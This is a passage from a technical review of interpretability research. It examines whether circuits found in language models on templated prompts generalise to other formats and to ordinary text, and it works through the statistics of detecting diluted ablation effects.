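Unlike the components described so far, some are active outside the circuit's context, on random text, for reasons unrelated to the circuit under study. *Successor Heads* (2023) examines heads that promote the next item in an ordered series, such as "Second" after "First". On ordinary text, one of these heads also promoted numbers greater than an earlier number and acronyms of earlier words. Succession was the most common behaviour, but the other two made up a non-negligible share of the cases where the head helped. After "the First Limited Corporation", the head could contribute to either "Second" or "FLC".

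Even if a researcher found this head using a list of ordinal numbers, it could well be active in an article about a company, where removing it would change the output without affecting any series. Similarly, heads that detect repeated tokens provide the first step of the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, and heads of the same type in Qwen3 help to signal that a label has repeated. Such a head can also respond to a repeated word in a passage that has no indirect object.

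The functions of a single neuron can be much less closely related. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied was active on "prime factors", on "International Coven" (presumably the start of "Covenant") and on a huge variety of other unrelated phrases. They warn that someone who looked only at the 20 passages with the highest activation would miss nearly all of this variety. Udell interpreted his features from highly activating texts, so his labels may describe only part of what those features respond to. SAEs are designed to separate such mixtures, but a feature may still have more than one meaning.

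### Three states behind a null average

At any given position in random text, a component of a circuit may be inactive, active without affecting the output, or performing a different function. In any of these cases, ablating it may show no clear effect.

If the component is inactive, as the Llama 2 head is on Wikipedia text, ablating it removes almost nothing. People usually have this inactive state in mind when they call a circuit context-specific.

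A component can have a substantial output even though removing it barely changes the prediction. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons that could distinguish German from English text fairly accurately at some point in training. Ablating most of these neurons individually had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. The model may have made little use of their outputs, or other neurons may have carried the same information. Later components can also change their outputs to compensate for an ablated neuron, which is known as self-repair. In any of these cases, the lack of an effect is not evidence that the neuron was inactive.

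Removing a component that is active in another job changes the output, but averaging may hide the changes. Suppose removing a successor head lowers one token's logit by 2 at each of 1,000 positions, but the token is different each time, such as "Second" in one passage and "FLC" in another. Averaged over all the positions, each token's logit would fall by only 0.002, so the ablation would show no clear effect even though the head affected every prediction in the sample.

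The average effect of an ablation on random text doesn't show whether the component was active or what it was doing. Recording the component's output on the same text would show whether it was active. If it was, the changes at individual positions would show whether removing it made a difference at any of them, and the affected tokens could indicate whether it was doing the circuit's job or another one.

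## Does a circuit found on one prompt format hold for other formats?

Few passages of random text exactly match the templates that researchers use to find circuits, but many involve the same tasks in other forms, such as a repeated name in a longer story, a sum written in words or a verb that has to agree with a distant subject. If a circuit handles these forms too, ablating it should make the model's predictions worse wherever they occur, but a circuit that handles only its own template could be inactive even where the model is doing the same task. Researchers have tested whether circuits hold across formats by varying the curated prompts, and the answer depends on what they vary and how they compare the circuits.

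### Repeating both names

Wang and colleagues describe the indirect object circuit as ruling out the repeated name and outputting the other one. In 2024, Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit on prompts where this procedure should fail. In the first variant, they inserted "Mary was happy" in the middle of the prompt, so both names occurred twice. In the second, they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurred three times and "John" twice. GPT-2 small still favoured "Mary", with odds of about 8 to 1 in the first variant and 3 to 1 in the second, down from about 33 to 1 on the original prompts.

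They then measured the original circuit's faithfulness, here its logit difference divided by the full model's, on 200 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

A perfect score is 1. On the second variant, the circuit favoured the right name much more strongly than the full model did, so it describes the model poorly even though its answers were better.

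The ablation caused this result. In the original prompts, "John" is the only repeated name, so the original circuit includes paths into the duplicate token heads only from the second "John". Testing the circuit replaces what those heads receive from every other token with an average. In the full model, the heads also detect that "Mary" is repeated, and one of the S-inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, the averaging removes the signal that "Mary" is repeated, so the S-inhibition heads always steer the name mover heads away from "John", which leads the circuit to the correct answer.

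Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, with all 110 original connections. The first variant needed 10 extra connections from the second "Mary", and the second variant needed another 10 from the third "Mary". With these additions, faithfulness was a little under 0.8 on both variants.

All of the heads carried over to the variants, but the description of what they do no longer held. That description also doesn't account for word order, yet both the model and the new circuit did better on the first variant when "Mary" came before "John". One head in layer 2 attended mostly to whichever name came first, and it may help determine which of the two repeated names the later heads suppress. These variants are a fairly mild test, since they only add a sentence or two to the same template.

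### Transfer between 136 pairs of variants

Later studies mostly use automatic methods, which treat a circuit as a set of edges, the direct connections that carry one component's output to a later component. One such method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), uses gradients to estimate how much the model's output would change if an edge carried its value from a contrasting prompt. It averages these estimates over the prompts in a dataset and keeps the edges with the highest averages.

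Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used this method to measure how well circuits transfer between variants of a task. They worked with four tasks:

- the indirect object task;
- addition;
- entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them;
- sequence completion, where the model has to continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the prompt.

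They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, for example with three people instead of two, passive sentences instead of active ones, or single letters instead of names. For each variant, they found a circuit using 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of the model's edges, and measured the circuit's faithfulness on 200 test prompts from its own variant and from others. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower on another variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than the noise, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts.

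The table shows the results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct combined. Each model took only the tasks it could do reasonably well.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

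When circuits transfer in only one direction between a pair of variants, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. The seven pairs with no transfer in either direction are the best evidence that a model can use different mechanisms for the same task, because neither circuit explains what the model does on the other variant.

About three-quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Some of the entity-binding failures were large. In the Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Sequence-completion circuits transferred every time, but that task had only three variants.

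The counts also depend on the criterion, under which any shortfall larger than the noise is a failure. The table therefore shows how often Rai and colleagues could detect a difference, which may still be small. Scores that are too high don't count as failures, so Nainani and colleagues' original circuit, with a faithfulness of 2.586, would have passed.

### One faithful circuit with several mechanisms

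Researchers often find a circuit on a varied set of prompts and, when its faithfulness is high, conclude that it is the mechanism for the whole set. Rai and colleagues tested this inference by mixing prompts from two tasks in equal parts and looking for a single circuit.

In the Llama model, the addition and entity binding circuits each did poorly on the other's task. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, which is worse than ablating everything, and the entity binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on mixed prompts did well on both tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity binding circuit. Of the mixed-prompt circuit's edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the addition circuit, 55% were only in the entity binding circuit, and 2%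 were in neither.

High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. This is probably because the method averages each edge's score across prompts. An edge that matters a lot to half of the prompts still gets a high average, so the method returns something close to the two circuits combined. A published circuit may similarly consist of several narrower ones, each active on only some of its curated prompts. Ablating it on a passage that activates only one of them would then test only that one.

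### Circuits traced one prompt at a time

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt to avoid averaging over prompts. The method starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and finds what makes each one attend to a particular token. It splits the residual stream into the contributions of earlier components along particular directions, called signals, and removes the most important signals until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become the edges of the circuit, and the method then repeats this for the heads that produced them.

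The circuits for the indirect object task formed distinct clusters. In GPT-2 small, they depended strongly on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes in wording. Heads received systematically different signals in different clusters. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the models used many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to a language.

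This fits with Nainani and colleagues' finding that every head carried over, because a head can do the same job on two prompts while relying on different information about which name to choose. The sensitivity to name order in GPT-2 small also agrees with their observation about the layer 2 head, although the two groups used different methods and prompts.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a sharper split in GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb to match the subject. They traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts built from different templates. The circuits were large enough that their faithfulness was within 0.2 of the ideal on average. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. The template also affected which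 circuits they found in Pythia-160M and for two other tasks.

Part of the variation between circuits comes from the discovery method. EAP-IG can return a noticeably different circuit for a new sample of prompts from the same templates. Wu and colleagues reduced this instability with a modified scoring rule that weights each gradient by how much the edge's activation changed at that step. They used this rule for the template comparison, and random variation would not produce two groups that match the templates.

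They conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers a task in every wording, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Training models to be sparse, which tends to make circuits more compact, did not clearly solve the problem. However, the overlap between edges is not enough to support their conclusion, because two sets of edges can have little in common and still carry out the same computation.

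### Circuits that look different and computations that are different

A model may have several routes that carry the same information. A method that looks for a small circuit needs to keep only one of them, and slight differences between prompts may determine which one it keeps. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested for this by changing the words in a prompt while keeping the task and format the same.

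Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common in the models' training data, or from a control set that mixed the bands. They found circuits by removing edges one at a time wherever this changed the output by less than a set amount. They did three runs for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

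Most of the difference that made the circuits look specialised also appeared between circuits from repeated searches within a single word-frequency band. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the Jaccard index (the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one) averaged 0.366 for two circuits from different bands and 0.385 for two from the same band. This gap was small but statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency does affect which edges the method keeps.

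Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the computations differed too:

- They ran each circuit on the other bands. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged 88% on a circuit's own band and 86% on the others.
- They took the edges common to all five conditions and added those specific to one band. In the same model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. The same number of random edges added only 1 point.
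- They replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, practically as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

All three results suggest that the circuits are largely interchangeable. Transfer was asymmetric in the largest model, where circuits from the two lower-frequency bands scored 92% on the two higher-frequency bands, but circuits from the higher-frequency bands scored only 72% on the lower ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were somewhat larger and contained most of the edges in the others. When they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry did not recur. Size can't explain the one-way transfers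 in Rai and colleagues' study, because that study compared circuits with the same number of edges.

If tests find no specialised computations, they could simply be unable to detect them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore ran a positive control, a case where they already knew there was a difference to find. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy from earlier in the prompt, as induction heads do. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall relied on different groups of components in six trained models. The researchers' usual procedure detected a difference in both structure and function in these models.

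The control shows that the tests can detect two clearly different computations. It is weaker evidence that they can detect subtle differences in larger models, and the transfer test could miss an advantage of a percentage point or two. The main result also concerns only word frequency. Changing the syntax, or asking about a different item in a list, could require a computation that changing the vocabulary doesn't.

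For this reason, the results don't contradict Rai and colleagues' finding that seven pairs failed to transfer in either direction. They show that low overlap alone is weak evidence of different computations. Rai and colleagues' own figures support this. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, so overlap did not distinguish these two groups. The median was lower, at 0.45, for pairs that transferred neither way.

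High overlap can also mislead, especially when researchers compare whole components. In their largest model, Bayat Makou and colleagues first kept only the edges common to all conditions, then also kept every other outgoing edge from the same components, which raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. A test that keeps whole heads may therefore overstate a circuit's accuracy by including connections outside the circuit, and two circuits with identical heads may still differ in the connections between them.

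### Formats that do not engage the circuit

In the studies above, the models could mostly do the task in each format. If a circuit fails to transfer there, the model probably has another way to reach the answer. A change of format can also make the model fail at the task.

de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87% with digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

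For each model and format, they estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's own answer, right or wrong. The top 1% of neurons on the digit problems made up the numeric circuit. The average Jaccard index between this circuit and the top 1% in each language was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Two random sets of this size would score about 0.005, so even the Italian overlap is well above chance. The three languages rank in the same order by accuracy. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English and Spanish, but the trend in Italian was not statistically significant.

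de Varda and colleagues then measured how strongly each problem in words engaged the numeric circuit, by adding up the contributions of its neurons. When engagement was low, the models almost never gave the right answer. When it was high, they were more likely to be right but still often failed. Engaging the numeric circuit was therefore close to necessary for success, but not sufficient.

This relationship is mainly statistical. Replacing the circuit's activations confirmed that its causal involvement predicts whether the model solves a problem, but de Varda and colleagues have no theory of why and did not work out what the neurons compute. In a comparison on one Llama model, uncertainty in the model's output explained about as much of the variation in correctness as the circuit's engagement did in English, and considerably more in Spanish and Italian.

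This result means that a passage in a random-text ablation can contain a circuit's task without the model using the circuit. Removing the numeric circuit might have little effect on a Spanish text full of spelled-out sums, but often because the model can't do those sums even with the circuit intact.

### An agreement circuit and an added adverb

Some circuits hold well beyond the templates they were found on. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They started from sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", where the verb has to agree with "keys" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinet".

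The circuit has only 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten of the neurons are active at the subject, mainly when it is a plural noun. The layer-13 head carries this information to the last word before the verb, where the other eight neurons raise or lower the scores of singular and plural verbs.

To test the circuit, Yao and colleagues ran the model on a sentence with a singular subject and replaced the circuit's activations with those from the plural version, or the other way round. They measured how far the model's preference between the two verb forms moved towards its preference on the other version. It moved 83% of the way on the original type of sentence, 89% or 80% with a relative clause between subject and verb, depending on the type of clause, and 78% with nothing in between. It moved 82% of the way both for subjects outside the original set and for 80 natural sentences from Wikipedia.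 They selected the Wikipedia sentences because these involve agreement, so this result can help show whether the circuit handles varied wording, but not how often the model uses it on random text.

Swapping activations between different types of sentence had a larger effect in one direction than in the other. Activations from the longer sentences moved the preference 85% to 93% of the way in sentences with nothing between subject and verb. Swaps in the other direction moved it only 53% to 59% of the way.

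Most small changes to the original template made little difference. Adding an adjective, an opening phrase or a longer distraction between subject and verb left the figure between 81% and 88%, but adding an adverb just before the verb lowered it to 42%. On the sentences with the adverb, the correct verb's log probability exceeded the incorrect verb's by an average of 3.70. Replacing the circuit's activations reduced this difference to 0.56, whereas changing the subject itself would have reversed it to −3.87.

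Yao and colleagues suggest that the last eight neurons may work only when the verb directly follows a noun phrase. They have not tested this, but if they are right, the first part of the circuit still passes on the subject's number in other sentences, and different neurons use it to choose the verb. The circuit would then be partly general and partly specific to its template, and ablating its last eight neurons would harm agreement less when an adverb comes before the verb.

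## What happens when circuits are removed on ordinary text or on other tasks?

Tests of a circuit on new formats still use sentences chosen to contain its task. A few studies have instead ablated components on ordinary text, or ablated one task's circuit while the model performs a different task.

### One attention head across OpenWebText

An early and unusually thorough study of this kind, *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), examined a single attention head, L10H7, in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. On the indirect object prompts, this head lowers the logit of the correct name, so it seems to work against the right answer.

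On OpenWebText, they found a more general role, which they call copy suppression. It has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love" again.
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The same rule explains what L10H7 does on the indirect object prompts. The name mover heads predict "Mary", which is already in the sentence, so L10H7 suppresses it, even though the prediction is right. The rule doesn't involve indirect objects, which nobody could have learned from those prompts alone.

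McDougall and colleagues studied the head on ordinary text by replacing its output with an average and examining the 5% of predictions where this raised the loss most. In 80% of the cases they sampled from these, the same token already in the text was among the model's ten strongest predictions at that point, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. The sample covers only cases where the head was most useful, so the head could be doing something else in the other 95%.

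They therefore also tested the head on all the text after deleting everything it does except copy suppression. From each attended token's contribution to the head's output, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own logit. They did this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. In the example, this would leave little more than the push against "love".

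They compared this with an ablation that removes the head's whole direct contribution to the output:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\bar{D}_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

Each $\bar{D}$ is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions, averaged over OpenWebText. The result was 76.9%, so when the head was reduced to copy suppression alone, the average divergence was 23.1% of what it was when the head's direct contribution was removed. The figure is the share of the head's effect on the output that copy suppression explains, not how often the head suppresses copying. In the 1% of predictions where ablating the head mattered most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

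McDougall and colleagues do not say exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly, so their explanation is incomplete. Still, few claims about a component's role have been tested on such a broad range of text.

Even so, the head has very little effect on the average loss. McDougall and colleagues plotted the loss with different paths from the head ablated, on an axis that runs only from about 3.030 to 3.044. Ablating the head therefore raised the loss by at most about 0.014, or less than half a percent. Half of the head's benefit came from just 5% of predictions. A head can have a real and well-understood role even if ablating it barely changes the average loss.

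### An induction circuit at selected positions

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looked for induction heads in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each token passes through only some of the MLP "experts", so processing it uses about 1 billion of the model's 7 billion parameters.

Xu found the circuit on 2,000 synthetic sequences, each with a pair of random tokens A B somewhere in the middle and a second A at the end, where an induction head should promote B. Four heads attended to B at least 50 times as strongly as to an average other token. Xu then ablated these heads on OpenWebText and, as a matched control, ablated random heads from the same layers. Removing the circuit reduced the model's accuracy 7.5 times as much as removing the control heads, and lowered the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much.

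This is good evidence that heads found on artificial sequences also do induction on real text. However, Xu measured the damage only at positions where the next token had already appeared in the passage, so copying could give the right answer. The average effect over all positions could be much smaller, for reasons given in the next section.

Some of the selected positions also probably had nothing for an induction head to match, because a word like "the" has usually appeared earlier in a passage whether or not the word before it is repeated. The effect may be larger at positions where there was a match.

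Xu reports only the ratios for this test, and they are hard to interpret without the underlying numbers. A ratio of 7.5 could mean a loss of 15 points against 2, or of 0.75 against 0.1. The ratio also depends on which random heads are in the control. On the synthetic sequences, removing the circuit reduced accuracy from 4.8% to zero, and removing the control heads reduced it to 1.3%, so the ratio of the losses was only 1.4. Xu attributes this to the many other heads in the same layers that help with induction.

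Chance may also have played a part. Xu repeated a similar control for a larger set of heads with eight more random draws. In OLMoE, accuracy after the ablation ranged from 3.9% to 15.6%. In Pythia 1B, accuracy was 36% with the original draw but averaged 8% across the eight new ones.

### A circuit that plain text barely reveals

Xu gives full figures for a much smaller model, with 51 million parameters, on both the circuit's own task and plain text. Xu trained the model on simple stories mixed with a retrieval task, in which it must recall a secret codeword mentioned earlier in the text. Four heads in the first layer attend back to the codeword. The table shows what happened when Xu zeroed these heads, or others in the same layer, late in training.

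| Heads removed | Codeword accuracy | Loss on plain text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| The four circuit heads | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four control heads | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| A random set | 83.1% | 1.754 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9% | 3.963 |

The circuit is clearly different from the controls on the codeword task but not on plain text, where removing it raised the loss by 0.117 and removing the four control heads raised it by 0.096. A reader couldn't tell what the circuit's four heads do from the plain-text results alone, because the damage is small and removing any four heads might cause it.

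The two tests need not differ this much. Earlier in training, removing the circuit raised the loss on plain text by 0.098, compared with about 0.04 for either control. The codeword task is also an extreme case, because an ordinary story is unlikely to contain anything like it.

### Groups of heads that nobody chose for a task

In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) looked for circuits without first choosing a task. An algorithm grouped heads that tended to focus their attention sharply on the same inputs, and Xu then put each group through what he calls a closure test. A group passes if ablating it raises the loss and lowers both accuracy and the correct token's logit, and if the damage is clearly greater than for five random groups of the same size. Passing shows that the model depends on the group, but it doesn't show what the group does.

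Three of the five tests used natural text, with one position measured in each of 2,000 passages. For OLMoE, Xu sorted the passages by which experts they used, because the algorithm found no structure across the full set of passages. The table therefore shows OLMoE's results separately for the passages that produced the group and for the rest.

| Model | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average for random groups | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in correct token's logit |
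|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −17.4 | −4.88 |
| Pythia 1B | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −6.8 | −3.00 |
| OLMoE, passages that produced the group | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.7 | −1.52 |
| OLMoE, other passages | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 | +1.2 | +0.24 |

The OLMo and Pythia groups passed. The OLMoE group failed because removing it improved the model's predictions on average, especially on passages that were not used to find the group. Xu concludes that these heads mostly add noise. The two tests on synthetic induction sequences, in OLMo and Pythia, also passed, but by only about two standard deviations of the controls.

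The OLMo result for the loss is 36 standard deviations, in large part because the five random groups differed little from one another, as Xu notes. The general protocol draws random groups from all of a model's other heads, whereas the OLMo group lies entirely in the first two layers. Early heads may matter more than most, so a fair control would have drawn random heads from those same two layers.

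The Pythia result depends on the measure. The correct token's logit fell by 3.00, which is more than 50 standard deviations from the controls, while the loss hardly changed. Xu takes this as a sign that later layers partly make up for the missing heads. The definition of the loss offers a simpler explanation:

$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_t e^{z_t} - z_{\text{correct}}$$

Here $z_t$ is the logit of token $t$. If $z_{\text{correct}}$ falls by 3.00 and the loss rises by only 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95, so the logits of the other leading candidates must have fallen by roughly as much as the correct token's. Lowering every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities, so most of that fall did not affect the prediction. The 6.8-point drop in accuracy is better evidence than the logit drop that the group matters. For the same reason, the 7.5-fold difference in accuracy in the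 OpenWebText induction test is stronger evidence than the 13.5-fold difference in the logit.

The positions were probably also not typical of natural text, because the intact models had an average loss of about 6 or more, twice that of the much smaller GPT-2 small on OpenWebText. This high loss may be why removing random heads lowered the loss. When a model is often confidently wrong, anything that makes it less confident can lower its loss.

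### The same heads on four different tasks

Ordinary text contains many behaviours at once. Testing a circuit on a few other tasks is narrower, but it can show which behaviours the circuit affects. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, did this with templated prompts for four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, making twelve pairs of task and model. Besides the indirect object task, they were:

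- greater-than, where the model completes the end year of an event and has to choose one later than the start year;
- successor, where it continues a series such as the days of the week;
- variable binding, where it recalls which of two people lives in which city.

One set of heads that Xu removed on every task was the previous-token circuit, made up of heads that attend mainly to the token just before the current one. Xu had identified them by this pattern and not by any of the four tasks. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the models:

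| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | −82 | +26 |
| Greater-than | 0 | −6 |
| Successor | −28 | −58 |
| Variable binding | −6 | −38 |

Heads with the same simple attention pattern were vital to one task, irrelevant to another and harmful to a third. Removing these heads nearly destroyed Pythia's performance on the indirect object task but improved OLMoE's. No two of the twelve model-task pairs had the same most important set of heads with a similar size of effect.

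Xu also chose heads by the attention pattern each task seemed to require, but removing some of them had the opposite of the expected effect. In Pythia, removing five heads that attended to the right city in the variable binding prompts raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token, and Xu suggests that their output interfered with the real computation. Attending to the right token therefore did not show that a head helped with the task.

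In other cases, whether an effect appeared depended on the measure. Removing the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left accuracy on the indirect object task about the same but cut the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. The correct name still usually scored higher than the other name, but by a much smaller margin, which accuracy doesn't measure.

This study had stronger controls than the two above, with ten random draws from the same layers for each main comparison. The controls showed that some large effects were not very specific. Removing the five heads chosen for the successor task in OLMo lowered accuracy by 81 points, but all five were in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 points on average.

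The ratios can also make an effect look too large. Removing the name mover heads in OLMoE did 34 times as much damage as removing the controls, 18 points against an average of about 0.5. Since the controls had a standard deviation of 5.1 points, their average could easily have been 2 points, which would have made the ratio 9. The heads do seem to matter, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much.

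### Circuits made of whole components are rarely specific

Li and Subramani made the comparison more systematic by finding a circuit for each task and testing how removing each circuit affected every task. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the indirect object task, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a science exam benchmark.

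For each task, they took 1,000 examples and found the 10% of components that contributed most to each. The task's circuit consisted of the components that were in this top 10% for at least half of the examples. They built one version of the circuit from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and another from individual MLP neurons. They used both EAP-IG, described in the last section, and relevance patching (RelP), which uses a different rule to trace the output back through the layers.

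Their specificity gap is how much accuracy on a task falls when its own circuit is removed, minus the average fall when each of the other five circuits is removed. They also measured consistency, which is the share of the components important on a single example that belong to the task's circuit.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
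| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Median consistency, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median consistency, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were therefore consistent but hardly specific, even though most of the circuits found with EAP-IG passed the necessity test. Replacing the components' outputs with averages gave gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points, similar to those from replacing them with zeros.

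Shared MLP blocks explain much of this. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are only about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a circuit, and in the two Gemma models they make up nearly all of the EAP-IG circuits. Seventeen components appeared in all six of Llama's EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads was an attention sink, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task.

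Li and Subramani did not determine what the shared blocks compute, but they suggest general functions such as recalling stored knowledge and converting tokens into a form that later layers can use. If so, removing a block takes away something that every task needs, much as removing the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small does. Each block also contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a block while relying on different neurons.

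To test whether the task-specific part of a circuit was hidden among the shared components, they removed the two parts separately. Removing the components shared by a pair of circuits did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing those found in only one circuit generally hurt other tasks at least as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was again the exception, as removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

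Two things make the gaps for whole components harder to interpret. If removing any of the circuits brings accuracy close to zero, the gap will be small even if the circuits do different things. The RelP circuits, which had the larger gap, were also not very important, since their average necessity (the extra damage from removing them rather than random components) was only 0.11.

By contrast, removing a neuron-level circuit mostly damaged its own task, but few of the neurons that mattered on one example mattered on most of the others. SAE features behaved much like neurons in Gemma-2-2B, the one model where Li and Subramani tested them, and were only slightly more consistent. Removing the neurons for the indirect object task did not change accuracy on that task at all, possibly because attention heads perform much of it.

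These experiments used curated tasks, but they suggest what to expect on random text. If a circuit contains whole MLP blocks, removing it will probably do damage almost everywhere. A clear effect on text unrelated to the claimed behaviour would then count against the circuit's specificity. But in the OLMoE induction test, a clear effect supported the claimed role, because Xu measured it where copying could help and compared it with the effect of removing other heads in the same layers.

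Udell's paths through GPT-2 small consist of SAE features, so they probably resemble the neuron-level circuits more than the circuits made of whole components. That makes it less surprising that his ablations had no clear average effect on OpenWebText, but it also suggests another explanation for that result. If the features that matter vary between examples, a path found on a single prompt may leave out most of the features the model uses for the same behaviour in other passages.

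## How large an average effect should random text show?

A component that matters at only a few positions normally has a small average effect, because the average includes all the positions where it does little. The copy-suppression head's average effect, at most about 0.014 in the loss, is normal for such a component. Researchers can estimate the expected average in advance and use it to work out how much text they need to detect the effect.

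### Dilution

Suppose a circuit is active at a fraction $p$ of positions. Removing it changes the loss by an average of $d$ where it is active and by an average of $b$ elsewhere. Over all positions,

$$\text{average effect} = p\,d + (1 - p)\,b$$

If removing the circuit causes only random noise elsewhere, $b$ is zero and the average effect is $p$ times the conditional effect $d$. A circuit that is active at one position in 1,000 would then have an average effect 1/1,000 the size of its conditional effect.

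### A worked example

In this invented example, a circuit is active at one position in 1,000 ($p = 0.001$), and removing it raises the loss there by 1 nat. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A rise of 1 nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7, which would lower it from 50% to 18%, for example. At all other positions, the change in loss has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. This $p$ is not unusually low, since feature 4.7780 on the parentheses path is active about half as often.

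The expected average effect is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 nats. Suppose a researcher tests 300 independent positions, roughly the scale of the test in *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, which used hundreds of snippets.

1. The chance that none of the 300 positions is active is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%.
2. The variance of the change at one position has two parts. The noise contributes 0.05² = 0.0025. The difference between active and inactive positions contributes $p(1-p)d^2$, or about 0.001. The total is 0.0035, so the standard deviation is 0.059.
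3. The standard error of the average is 0.059 / √300 = 0.0034.
4. The expected average is therefore 0.001 / 0.0034, or about 0.3 standard errors.

An average usually has to be about two standard errors from zero to count as significant. This test would give a null result about 95% of the time, the same rate as for a circuit with no effect. Even a sample that happened to include one active position would not reach significance, because the one large value would raise the average to about 0.0033 but also raise the standard error to about 0.0044.

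Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the sample size needed to compare two language models on the same questions. The intact and ablated models are two such models, with text positions in place of questions. In this case the formula reduces to

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the average effect to detect and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the change. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $\delta$, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Their sum squared is about 7.85, so the test needs 7.85 × 0.0035 / 0.001², or about 27,500 positions.

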